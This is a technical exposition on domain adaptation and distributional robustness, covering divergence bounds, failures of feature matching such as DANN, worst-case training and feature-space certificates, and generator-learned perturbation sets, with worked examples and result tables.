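$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_Z,Q_Z)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\Pr\nolimits_{P_Z}[h\ne h']-\Pr\nolimits_{Q_Z}[h\ne h']\big|.$$

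The third is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single head can achieve:

$$\lambda_g=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_P(h\circ g)+R_Q(h\circ g)\big].$$

The proof compares $h$ with the head $h^*$ that achieves this minimum. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two heads disagree on the target. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

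Unlabeled data are enough to estimate the divergence, for example by training a classifier to tell source features from target features. The estimate doesn't converge as slowly as estimates of Wasserstein distances, but it can still need a lot of data. For a linear head on 512 features, the theorem's sampling term at 95% confidence is about 1.4 with 100,000 unlabeled examples from each distribution, which makes the bound vacuous. With ten million from each, the term is about 0.17.

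No amount of unlabeled data reveals $\lambda_g$. In the two-attribute example, with all functions of the features allowed as heads, the terms are as follows:

| Encoder keeps | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error $\lambda_g$ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 if the head uses $b$, 0.5 if it uses $a$ |
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
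| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding $b$ moves the entire 0.5 from a term the user can estimate to one they can't. Without target labels, the user can't tell the last two rows apart.

Johansson and colleagues prove that encoding can never increase the divergence or decrease the joint error. Heads on features are a subset of the classifiers on inputs, so the divergence is a maximum over fewer pairs and the joint error is a minimum over fewer classifiers. In a similar example of theirs with a worse outcome, the source fills two diagonally opposite quadrants of a square, the target fills the other two, and the label depends on the sign of the second coordinate. Keeping either coordinate alone gives zero source error and identical feature distributions, but the target error is 0 if the encoder keeps the second coordinate and 100% if it keeps the first.

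Ben-David and colleagues regard a small joint error as the most relevant case for adaptation. That assumption is reasonable if someone chose the features because they work in both settings, but much less safe if training changes the encoder to reduce the divergence.

### Training an encoder to match features

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains its encoder and head to fit the source labels, and also trains the encoder so that a second classifier cannot distinguish source features from target features. This reduces the first two terms of the bound but does not account for the third.

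*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample that shows this can fail badly. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and the target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 labels both correctly.

Now let the encoder add 1 to negative inputs and subtract 1 from positive ones. Both feature distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the source label is now 1 above 1/2, and the target label is 1 below 1/2. At every feature value, any head is wrong in exactly one of the two domains:

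$$R_P(h\circ g)+R_Q(h\circ g)=1\quad\text{for every } h.$$

A head that makes no errors on the source misclassifies every target example. The joint error has risen from 0 to 1. The labeled distance is 0.5, because each class has moved by half a unit.

Matching feature distributions also causes errors whenever class proportions differ. Suppose half the source images are dogs but 90% of the target images are. If the feature distributions match, any head predicts "dog" equally often in both domains. That share cannot equal both 50% and 90%, so the source and target error rates add up to at least 40%. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that the distance between the label distributions is at most the distance between the feature distributions plus the two errors.

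The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove has a different form:

$$R_P(h\circ g)+R_Q(h\circ g)\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(P_Y,Q_Y)-d_{JS}(P_Z,Q_Z)\big)^2,$$

provided the difference in parentheses is not negative. Here $P_Y$ and $Q_Y$ are the label distributions, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which lies between 0 and 1. For the dogs it gives only 7.3%, so it is far from tight. It gives 0 for their own counterexample, where both domains have equal class proportions, as they point out. Equal class proportions are therefore no guarantee that matching is safe.

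In experiments with DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving.

On satellite images, Cai and colleagues measured where the losses occurred. The source images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. Their decomposition, applied to the features of the last hidden layer, gave these losses of accuracy in percentage points:

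| Cause of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the features (both terms) | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Change in labels given features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features more alike across domains, as intended. But the relation between features and labels became less stable, which offset almost all the benefit, and DANN did no better on the target overall. This result on real images is close to the trade-off in the two-attribute example.

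Matching features sometimes works. Johansson and colleagues cite results for a shift from plain handwritten digits to digits laid over photographs, where using unlabeled target images raised accuracy from just over 55% to more than 80%. The background is irrelevant to the label here, so removing it from the features helps.

DANN did steadily worse as digit classes were removed from the target. Yet a new head, fitted to target labels on the same features, did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target. The encoder had kept the information about the digits but arranged it so that the source-trained head misclassified them. A high target error therefore doesn't prove that the encoder has discarded information.

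### Different images with the same features

Encoders also merge different inputs without being trained to match domains. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for images that a person would put in different classes but that produce the same activations in a network. They built an invertible image network and split its final output into the logits, which are the class scores used to make the prediction, and everything else.

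Combining the logits of one image with the remaining output values of another, then running an invertible network backward, produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first. This method could give almost any image content any set of 1,000 ImageNet logits. For ResNet-152, a standard non-invertible network, a gradient search found similar images with approximately equal logits.

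If a target consisted of such images, with each logit vector appearing as often as it does in the source, the unlabeled distance between source and target in logit space would be zero, yet the classifier could be wrong on every target image. Such a target is unlikely to arise by accident, since the researchers constructed the images. The result also concerns only the logits, and features from an earlier layer may preserve more information. Still, it shows that a classifier can be highly accurate on natural images while mapping very large sets of images to the same logits.

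Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which a network can minimize without using every cue that predicts the label. In the two-attribute source, $a$ alone brings the loss to zero, so also using $b$ cannot lower it further. Compression also removes information that is not needed to predict the source label. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) considers inputs with two independent parts, only one of which determines the label. The smallest representation that keeps all information about the label then contains no information about the other part.

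Robust training can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small input perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to edits that change the true class but not the prediction. Some of these edits fall within the perturbation radius in which the network was trained to keep its prediction unchanged.

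### Encoders that discard nothing

One remedy is to require both the Lipschitz bound and the lower bound on distortion, $\|g(x)-g(x')\|\ge m\|x-x'\|$ with $m>0$. Different inputs then have different features, and the unlabeled feature distance is at least $m$ times the distance between the input distributions. In the two-attribute example, an encoder that keeps both attributes has $m=L=1$. Half the mass has to move by 1, so the unlabeled distance is 0.71, the same as the labeled distance, and the user can detect the shift without labels.

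The remedy removes much of what made feature space attractive. It rules out continuous encoders with fewer features than pixels, and harmless changes such as a new ink color count toward the distance again. A small $m$ reduces this drawback but also weakens the protection. Johansson and colleagues note that an invertible encoder cannot increase the overlap between source and target. As a compromise, they suggest training the encoder so that another network can approximately reconstruct the input from the features. They conjecture that this limits the harm but do not prove it.

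Making a network invertible may also reduce its accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network had an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50 and 30.4% for the smaller ResNet-18.

Invertibility also doesn't guarantee that the head uses the information the encoder keeps. The network that produced the strange images was invertible, but its logits did not use most of the output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore add a second classifier that predicts the label from the values outside the logits, and train the network to make it fail. They prove that the logits then keep all the label information under a shift, provided that the shift does not make the other values more informative about the label and that knowing those values does not make the logits more informative about it.

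The two-attribute shift can violate the second assumption. Suppose the network predicts from $a$ and also stores whether $a$ and $b$ differ. This representation is invertible because $a$ and the stored value together determine $b$. In the source, the attributes never differ, so the stored value is constant, the second classifier learns nothing from it, and the network meets the training objective. In the target, neither $a$ nor the stored value alone carries information about the label, but together they determine it. The head still predicts $a$, so its error is 50%.

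*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for generating text, almost never map different prompts to exactly the same features. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, if the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. But those states can be arbitrarily close, and real networks store numbers with finite precision, so the theorem does not supply a useful value of $m$.

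### When discarding information is safe

Discarding information can be just what a user wants, as with the color of a digit. Under covariate shift, what an encoder discards is harmless for every possible target if and only if

$$g(x)=g(x')\;\Longrightarrow\;P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x')$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ that the source or target can produce. If this holds, the average in the formula for $Q(y\mid z)$ is an average of equal values, so the weights do not matter. Matching feature distributions then imply equal risk for every head. If it fails for some pair of inputs, a target made up of only one of them can have a different label distribution at the same features.

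A particular target distribution may be harmless even if the condition fails, because the changes can cancel out in the average. If the feature distributions are close but not identical, labels must also change little between nearby feature vectors.

The usual criterion for a good representation is weaker. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines features as sufficient for the label if they have as much mutual information with it as the input does, $I(x;y)=I(z;y)$. Sufficiency is a property of one distribution. In the two-attribute source, $a$ is sufficient because it carries the full bit of information about the label, but in the target it carries none. The pairs of inputs that break the condition, such as $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, never occur together in the source.

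No learning method can guarantee low target error from source data alone if the labels are unrestricted in some region that the source does not cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that two targets can then agree with everything observed in the source but disagree in that region, so a learner cannot guarantee low error on both. Unlabeled target data can show that target inputs fall in the region, but they do not determine the labels there.

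Prior knowledge about the labeling rule can lower the achievable error on the target. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over the labeling rules that are plausible given the data. It proves that the remaining uncertainty about the target's labels sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. In the example, if "the label is $a$" and "the label is $b$" are equally plausible, the lowest achievable average error is 25%, because the rules disagree on half of the target inputs and the best guess on those inputs is right half the time. If the user is 90% sure that the label is $b$, the lowest achievable average error falls to 5%. The improvement comes entirely from what the user knew beforehand, for instance that backgrounds do not determine species.

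Broader source data can also help. Vuong and colleagues assume that some underlying factors determine the label in every environment, while others are only correlated with it. They prove that a head that is optimal in every environment exists if and only if the encoder keeps all the information about the factors that determine the label. Good performance on the source data does not guarantee this, even with unlimited data. It does if, for example, the source environments together contain every combination of the two kinds of factors.

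In the two-attribute case, this means the source must include some inputs where $a$ and $b$ differ. If they differ on 2% of source inputs, an encoder that keeps only $a$ has a source error of 2%. Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep $b$, though only weakly if there are few such examples. For real images, however, a few training environments are not enough to establish that every relevant combination is present, and Vuong and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify such conditions in practice.

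They also prove that the most compressed encoder that fits the source loses needed information unless a condition of this kind holds. Their experiment on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, is consistent with this. They trained on three of the styles, tested on the fourth, and penalized the amount of information the features carried about the input. Raising the penalty a hundredfold barely changed accuracy on photographs, from 97.7% to 97.5%, but lowered accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%. They attribute the difference to sketches containing fewer cues to the label than the other styles, so a model needs to keep the ones that remain.

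## Worst-case training and certificates in image models

Volpi and colleagues use distance in feature space to generate training images, and Mehra and colleagues use it to compute an upper bound on a model's loss. Both groups take features from the network's last hidden layer, so the head is linear, and both keep the labels fixed. The main difference is that Volpi's adversary searches over images and Mehra's searches over feature vectors.

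### Generating hard images

The method of Volpi and colleagues alternates between training and attack. In their digit experiments, the network takes 100 training steps. The adversary then changes the pixels of each sampled image $x_i$ by 15 steps of gradient ascent on

$$\ell(f(x),y_i)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|g(x)-g(x_i)\|^2.$$

The first term favors images that the network gets wrong, and the second penalizes changes to their features. Pixel changes that leave the features the same incur no penalty. Each round adds the new images to the dataset with their original labels. After $K$ rounds, the network trains on the enlarged dataset in the ordinary way.

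A larger $\gamma$ corresponds to a smaller radius, as in the duality formula. However, the adversary can start a later round from images it generated earlier, and the penalty then applies only to the distance from those images. Images can therefore drift farther from the originals than a single round allows, so the method as a whole has no fixed radius.

### The Newton step and the penalty

Suppose the adversary could choose any feature vector. Near an example's features $z$, a second-order approximation of the loss gives the adversary this objective for a move $d$:

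$$\nabla\ell^\top d+\tfrac12 d^\top H d-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|d\|^2,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ and $H$ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the features. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d=(\gamma I-H)^{-1}\nabla\ell.$$

Newton's method also steps to the stationary point of a quadratic approximation. Here the penalty $\gamma$ keeps the step short, and when $\gamma$ is large, the step is close to the gradient step $\nabla\ell/\gamma$.

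For a linear head with class weight vectors $w_k$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is $\sum_k p_k w_k-w_y$, where $y$ is the true class. With two classes, the adversary therefore moves the features in the direction of the other class's weight vector minus the true class's. With $m$ classes, every worst-case move is a combination of differences between weight vectors, so it lies in a subspace of at most $m-1$ dimensions. For ten digits, that is at most nine dimensions, however many features the encoder has.

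Substituting the gradient step into the objective gives the equivalent regularizer:

$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\approx\;\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|w_y-\sum_k p_k w_k\Big\|^2.$$

The published theorem omits the factor of 1/2, but the factor appears in its proof. With $\gamma=40$ and two classes whose weight vectors are 4 apart, the penalty is 0.05 for an example that the model classifies with 50% confidence and 0.00002 for one at 99%. The penalty therefore mainly affects examples near the decision boundary.

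The theorem also requires $\gamma$ to exceed a constant that depends on the head. For ten weight vectors of length 1, the constant is 20, but many of the experiments used $\gamma=1$. The regularizer may therefore poorly describe what the method did in practice.

### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit datasets. They tried 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and the number of rounds. Accuracies in percent were:

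| Target | Ordinary training | $\gamma=1$, four rounds | Range over all 44 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.3 | 33.5 | 28.4–34.6 |
| Digits over photographs (MNIST-M) | 54.8 | 58.4 | 53.9–60.1 |
| Synthetic digits (SYN) | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.5–45.0 |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 78.9 | 76.8 | 75.8–78.8 |

The gains on the three more distant targets were modest but fairly consistent. Performance on USPS, which resembles MNIST, got worse in every setting. Volpi and colleagues attribute this decline to optimizing for the worst case, which leads the method to explore images far from the source.

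The value of $\gamma$ made little difference. With four rounds, accuracy on house numbers varied between 30.4% and 34.6% as $\gamma$ went from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, without a clear trend. At $10^{-6}$ the penalty for moving features is practically zero unless the features are very large, yet accuracy was 32.8%. This suggests that the images stayed close to the originals largely because of the limit of 15 gradient steps.

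Volpi and colleagues found that penalizing feature distance worked better than penalizing pixel distance, in a comparison with one round and $\gamma=10^4$. But the two distances have different units, so the same $\gamma$ allows different amounts of movement in each space. The pixel version may have done worse only because its images changed less.

They also compared their method with ADDA, which adapts a network using unlabeled images from the target domain. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M, but their method was better on synthetic digits even though it used no target images.

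The street-scene experiments used computer-generated images of a highway, a New York-like city and an old European town. The networks labeled every pixel, and their score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Each network was trained on images of one place under one condition, such as fog or night, and tested on the other two places under five conditions.

Networks trained on the highway improved in all 50 comparisons. Those trained on night images had the largest average gain, with the score rising from 13.1 to 21.8. Volpi and colleagues think that ordinary training at night leaves a strong bias toward dark scenes, which the generated images help overcome. For networks trained on the city in spring, the score fell in nine of ten comparisons, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9. Someone with images from only one place could not have predicted which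 of these results they would get.

### What successors changed

Later researchers mostly tried to make the generated images differ more from the source. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that the penalty on feature distance severely limits how far examples can move, and adds a term to relax this limit.

Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, keep the charge but change what the adversary can do to an image. Instead of editing pixels, it chooses the settings of up to three standard transformations, such as rotation or a change of hue. Their comparison includes RandAugment, which applies transformations at random without searching for a worst case. The table gives average accuracies in percent on the target domains:

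| Method | Digits | Photographs to art, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | Photographs to five other styles (DomainNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search (2018 method) | 54.6 | 37.8 | 24.3 |
| Random transformations | 66.4 | 44.6 | 26.3 |
| Worst-case transformations | 80.1 | 64.1 | 27.1 |

Ordinary training reached 49.3% on the digits. Random transformations beat the pixel search on all three benchmarks, so knowing which kinds of change are plausible helped more than finding the worst pixels. The search over transformations did even better, although its training procedure also differs from RandAugment's in other ways. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the search over transformations made little difference, with 5.9% accuracy on quick drawings compared with 4.3% for the pixel search.

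Zheng and colleagues also plotted source, target and generated digits in the network's feature space. Most images from the pixel search lay very close to the source and covered little of the targets, while images from the transformation search spread widely over the targets. The plot is only qualitative evidence, but it bears directly on whether the worst case resembles real shifts. Both methods penalize feature distance, so the difference comes from the changes the adversary can make to an image.

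Two methods perturb features directly. *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (Yan, Heidari and Guo, 2025) moves features along noisy gradients and stores the results. The head then receives each image's features together with a weighted average of the stored ones. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works with CLIP and changes the mean and variance of each feature channel, which restricts the adversary to something like style changes.

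Both report state-of-the-art accuracy on standard benchmarks. However, Cheng and colleagues also use text descriptions written by a language model and a second set of predictions based on similarity to the source domains, so it is hard to tell how much the worst-case step contributed. They note that DRO has brought limited practical improvements to this field.

### Computing a certificate from features

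Mehra and colleagues start from a trained network and ask how high its loss could be at a given distance. Their algorithm, Cert-DG, computes

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big(\ell(h(z),y_i)-\gamma\|z-g(x_i)\|^2\big)\Big\}.$$

The calculation alternates between moving each feature vector to increase the expression in parentheses and adjusting $\gamma$. It lowers $\gamma$ if the mean squared distance moved is below $\rho^2$ and raises it otherwise. With 1,000 examples, this takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

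Distance 1 is again the reference length, the distance to the nearest distribution on which the head gets everything wrong. A cross-entropy certificate keeps rising past distance 1 because wrong predictions can become more confident.

A companion training method, DR-DG, sets the radius to $F$ times the reference length. It finds high-loss features within that radius, then trains the encoder and head on them alongside the objective of an existing method, such as Wasserstein matching (WM) or G2DM. WM reduces the Wasserstein distance between the features of several source domains, and G2DM trains the encoder so that classifiers can't tell those domains apart.

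### Certified and actual losses

In the PACS experiments, the networks were trained on cartoons and sketches and tested on art and photographs. The certificate for each target is the worst-case loss at that target's distance. The losses appear to be cross-entropies, which Mehra and colleagues use for DR-DG, so uniform guessing among the seven classes would give a loss of $\log 7\approx1.95$. The DR-DG rows use $F=0.75$.

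| Training | Art: accuracy | Art: loss | Art: certificate | Photo: accuracy | Photo: loss | Photo: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 73.2% | 0.82 | 2.63 | 91.6% | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| WM with DR-DG | 74.2% | 0.88 | 1.53 | 89.4% | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| G2DM | 75.7% | 1.16 | 11.57 | 89.6% | 0.45 | 11.23 |
| G2DM with DR-DG | 70.7% | 1.05 | 8.26 | 85.7% | 0.50 | 8.29 |

Without DR-DG, all four certificates are vacuous. G2DM's certificates are more than five times what uniform guessing would give, even though it classified most of the images correctly. For G2DM, art and photographs both lay at a distance of about 1.2, so their certificates are almost equal even though its accuracy on them differs by 14 points.

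The certificates were also poor predictors of which model was more accurate. On art, G2DM's certificate was more than four times as high as WM's, but its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. Mehra and colleagues note that WM explicitly reduces Wasserstein distances between the source domains, which may help it on a certificate that uses the same distance.

DR-DG brought WM's certificates below 1.95, but accuracy on photographs fell by about two points. Accuracy on art rose by one point, but it fell by about two and four points at the two smaller radii, so the gain may be due to chance.

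Accuracy fell more on rotated digits, where the networks trained on digits at 0 and 15 degrees. For digits at 45 degrees, DR-DG at its largest radius lowered the certificate from WM's 3.76 to 1.77, compared with a loss of 2.30 for uniform guessing, but it also lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 54.5%. At 30 degrees, the certificate fell from 1.87 to 0.87 and accuracy from 92.1% to 86.9%.

Combined with WM, DR-DG strengthened the guarantee but raised the actual loss on all four of these targets at every radius tested, as one would expect of a conservative method. With G2DM, its effect on actual loss was mixed. Mehra and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between guarantee and performance, and compare it with the one between robustness and accuracy in adversarial training. They count the smaller gap between certified and actual loss as a benefit because it makes a benchmark result more representative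 of other targets at the same distance, but the gap shrank partly because the actual loss rose.

The certificates may also fall partly because the distances are shorter. DR-DG changes the encoder, and Mehra and colleagues observe that corrupted images then lie closer to the source. The lower certificate for art can therefore reflect both a lower worst-case loss at a given distance and a smaller distance between art and the source.

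A certificate below the loss of uniform guessing can still fail to guarantee any correct predictions. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log2\approx0.69$, so an average loss at or above that value is compatible with every prediction being wrong. The lowest certificate Mehra and colleagues report for these four targets is 0.80, so none of the certificates guarantees that the model classifies even one image correctly.

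### What is exact and what is approximate

A poor choice of $\gamma$ only loosens the certificate, but if the search over features doesn't reach the maximum, the certificate can be too low to be valid.

With a linear head, one can establish when the search is reliable. The second derivative of the cross-entropy in any direction is the variance of the classes' weights in that direction, under the predicted probabilities. It is at most $D^2/4$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two weight vectors. The charge has a second derivative of $2\gamma$, so the expression has a single peak whenever

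$$\gamma>\frac{D^2}{8}.$$

Gradient ascent with a suitable step size then converges to the maximum. For smaller $\gamma$, the objective can have several peaks, for example one toward each wrong class, and gradient ascent may converge to a lower one. Keeping $\gamma$ above the threshold preserves the guarantee but makes it looser at large radii.

Other losses allow an exact calculation. The hinge loss and the modified version that Mehra and colleagues use are each the maximum of a few linear functions. For a linear function $a^\top z+b$, the maximum after the charge is

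$$a^\top g(x)+b+\frac{\|a\|^2}{4\gamma},$$

so one can calculate this for each function and take the largest result.

For the 0-1 loss, the inner maximum depends only on the distance from the example to the nearest misclassified feature vector. For a correctly classified example and a linear head with class scores $s_k$, this distance is

$$\min_{k\ne y}\frac{s_y-s_k}{\|w_y-w_k\|}.$$

Mehra and colleagues instead used an adversarial attack to estimate the distance to the nearest misclassified point, and the attack succeeded on more than 95% of points. If the attack finds a misclassified point that isn't the nearest one, it overestimates this distance, and the certified error comes out too low. The overestimate also lengthens the unit of distance, so targets appear closer than they are.

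Volpi and colleagues' search passes through the whole network, so it has no comparable test for a single peak. This matters less for training, because an image can be useful without being the worst one.

### The case for certifying in feature space

Mehra and colleagues prefer feature space because pixel distances between domains are too large to certify anything, as with the digits rotated by 75 degrees. This is a good reason not to use pixel distances, but it does not show that feature distances are small enough. For G2DM, art and photographs still lay beyond distance 1 in feature space, where an accuracy certificate is also vacuous.

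Their computational argument is stronger, because the search through a linear head is easy and, for some losses, exact. But the distance must then account for the whole relationship between images and features, which is the difficult part.

Measuring distance only in the feature directions that affect predictions could tighten these certificates without changing the model. The PACS encoder has 128 features, but with seven classes the predictions depend on at most six directions among them. Movement in the other 122 directions cannot change a prediction, yet it counts toward a target's distance. Ignoring that movement leaves the worst-case loss at each radius the same and puts no target farther away, so each target's certificate can only tighten or stay the same. Distance is also easier to estimate from a sample in fewer dimensions, which is why Mehra and colleagues had already reduced the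 encoder's output to 128 features.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives further evidence that real shifts need large radii, even in feature space. Using features from pretrained networks, Wang, Xie and colleagues drew a separate ball around each class, with a radius just large enough to include that class in every source domain. On VLCS, a benchmark built from four photograph collections, the balls overlapped for all ten pairs of classes. When two balls overlap, an adversary can give both classes the same feature distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

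These distances probably overstate the problem, because the experiments used at most 25 images per class and domain. Even two samples that small from the same distribution would be far apart in the 4,096-dimensional feature space used for VLCS. To keep the classes distinguishable, Wang and colleagues required the worst-case distributions of different classes to stay a minimum distance apart. This makes the problem solvable, but it excludes any target in which two classes are closer than that minimum.

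### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds worst-case risk by combining a Lipschitz constant for the loss with one for the network, obtained from the network's parameters or from a verifier that never underestimates that constant. The bound does not depend on a gradient search finding the maximum. But it assumes covariate shift, and the radius must be set by design or come from a validated estimator.

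*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) addresses the looseness of Lipschitz bounds. It defines $\Delta(t)$ as the largest increase in loss that moving any training example by at most $t$ can cause, then takes the smallest concave function that lies on or above $\Delta$. For an order-1 ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case risk exceeds the average training loss by at most the value of this concave function at $\rho$.

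For example, suppose the loss stays constant until an example has moved by 1, then jumps by 2 and stays there. No finite Lipschitz constant exists, so the Lipschitz bound is useless. The gradient estimate of the increase is zero, because the loss is flat around every example. The smallest concave function above $\Delta$ is $2t$ up to $t=1$ and 2 after that, so the bound on the increase at $\rho=0.25$ is 0.5. An adversary can achieve exactly this increase by moving a quarter of the examples by 1.

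Calculating $\Delta$ for a deep network is hard, so Chu uses a looser score that can be computed layer by layer and handles attention and layer normalization. In a regression experiment on real data, the score gave tighter and more informative results than the Lipschitz and gradient methods. A tighter bound helps with targets whose distance is known, but it cannot remove the part of the gap that arises because equally distant targets have different losses.

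*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives certificates whose bounds do not grow with the number of parameters and also apply to domain generalization. The bounds depend instead on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of possible examples, and that number usually grows exponentially with the space's dimension.

An earlier alternative, *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), replaces Wasserstein distance with Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability two distributions give to the same examples. The bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss on the source, so it works for any architecture. In a synthetic test, network size barely affected the bound, while two Wasserstein certificates became loose. But Hellinger distance takes its maximum value whenever two distributions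 share no examples, however similar their examples are. A ball large enough to include drawings would then include every distribution, unless an encoder first gave drawings and photographs some features in common.

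## Sets learned from examples of the shift

The adversaries in the earlier methods can choose feature vectors that no image produces, or edit pixels in ways no camera would record, because the definition of the set uses little or no information about real shifts. If a user has examples of the shift, such as photographs of the same streets in sunshine and in fog, a network can learn the set from them.

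The network is a generator, $G$. It takes an input $x$ and a vector $u$, the latent code, and returns an altered version of $x$. One code might produce light fog and another dense fog. The learned set around $x$ consists of everything the generator produces from codes in a ball:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{G(x,u):\|u\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Replacing each source example with a member of its own set, and keeping its label, gives an ambiguity set of distributions. As with the $W_\infty$ ball, the worst-case risk is then an average of separate maxima:

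$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(G(x,u)),y)\Big].$$

Every member of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is an array of pixels that the encoder can process, so its features are reachable by construction. Two images that differ greatly in pixels can also have nearby codes. But the set contains only what the generator has learned to produce. A generator trained on fog is unlikely to produce drawings, whereas a large enough ball in feature space includes the features of drawings even if nobody anticipated them.

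### What the set should contain

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains the generator on pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an altered version of $x$. It defines two properties the resulting set should have.

The "necessary subset" property holds for a pair $(x, \tilde x)$, with error $\delta$, if some member of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ lies within $\delta$ of $\tilde x$. This is a form of coverage, and a user can check it on held-out pairs. It does not limit the size of the set, since the set of all images satisfies it with zero error.

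A set has the "sufficient likelihood" property if the distribution of its random samples gives $\tilde x$ at least a chosen probability density. Each sample is the image generated from a code $u$, plus normal noise, where $u$ comes from a normal distribution cut off at radius $\varepsilon$. This property makes a set useful for data augmentation, because its random samples tend to resemble real alterations.

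Their generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which has three networks. The first takes both images of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over codes, the posterior. The second takes only $x$ and outputs another normal distribution, the prior, with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $\sigma(x)$. The third, the decoder, turns $x$ and a code into an image. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing $\tilde x$ from posterior codes, plus a penalty on the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Without the penalty, the codes for real alterations could lie anywhere, and a ball around the prior mean might not contain them. To produce $G(x,u)$, the decoder receives the code $\mu(x)+\sigma(x)u$, so $u$ measures distance from the prior mean in standard deviations.

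### The coverage theorem

Suppose that, for a given pair, the average log-likelihood of $\tilde x$ under posterior codes is at least $R$, and that the KL divergence in dimension $i$ of the code is at most $K_i/2$. Let $m$ be the number of pixel values, and let $r$ be the radius of a ball that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution over codes. Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1 states that some code $u$ satisfies both

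$$\|u\|\le Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|G(x,u)-\tilde x\|^2\le\frac{-2R-m\log(2\pi)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $B$ is the square root of the largest $b_i$, where $b_i$ is the larger solution of $b-\log b=1+K_i$. It limits how much wider the posterior can be than the prior in any dimension. In words, if a generator reconstructs a pair well from codes that are likely under the prior, then some code in a ball of known size generates a close copy of $\tilde x$.

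The numerator of the error bound is an upper bound on the average squared error over posterior codes. If every code in a ball holding half the posterior had squared error more than twice this numerator, the average would exceed it. So some code in the ball has squared error at most twice the numerator, which is the case $\alpha=1/2$. The rest of the proof bounds this code's distance from the prior mean instead of the posterior mean. The difference in widths stretches the distance by at most $B$, and the difference in means adds at most $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$.

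A second theorem gives the likelihood property by bounding the average error of random codes from the ball. Its bound is larger than the first theorem's by a factor that grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and the radius.

The coverage theorem is loose at the scale of the experiments. For corrupted photographs, Wong and Kolter report an average KL divergence of 69.3 with about 500 code dimensions. For a pair with this divergence, $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ is 11.8, and $B$ is at least 1.4. A ball holding half the probability has a radius of about 22, so the smallest radius the theorem can guarantee for the code is about 43, whereas the set they used has a radius of 28.

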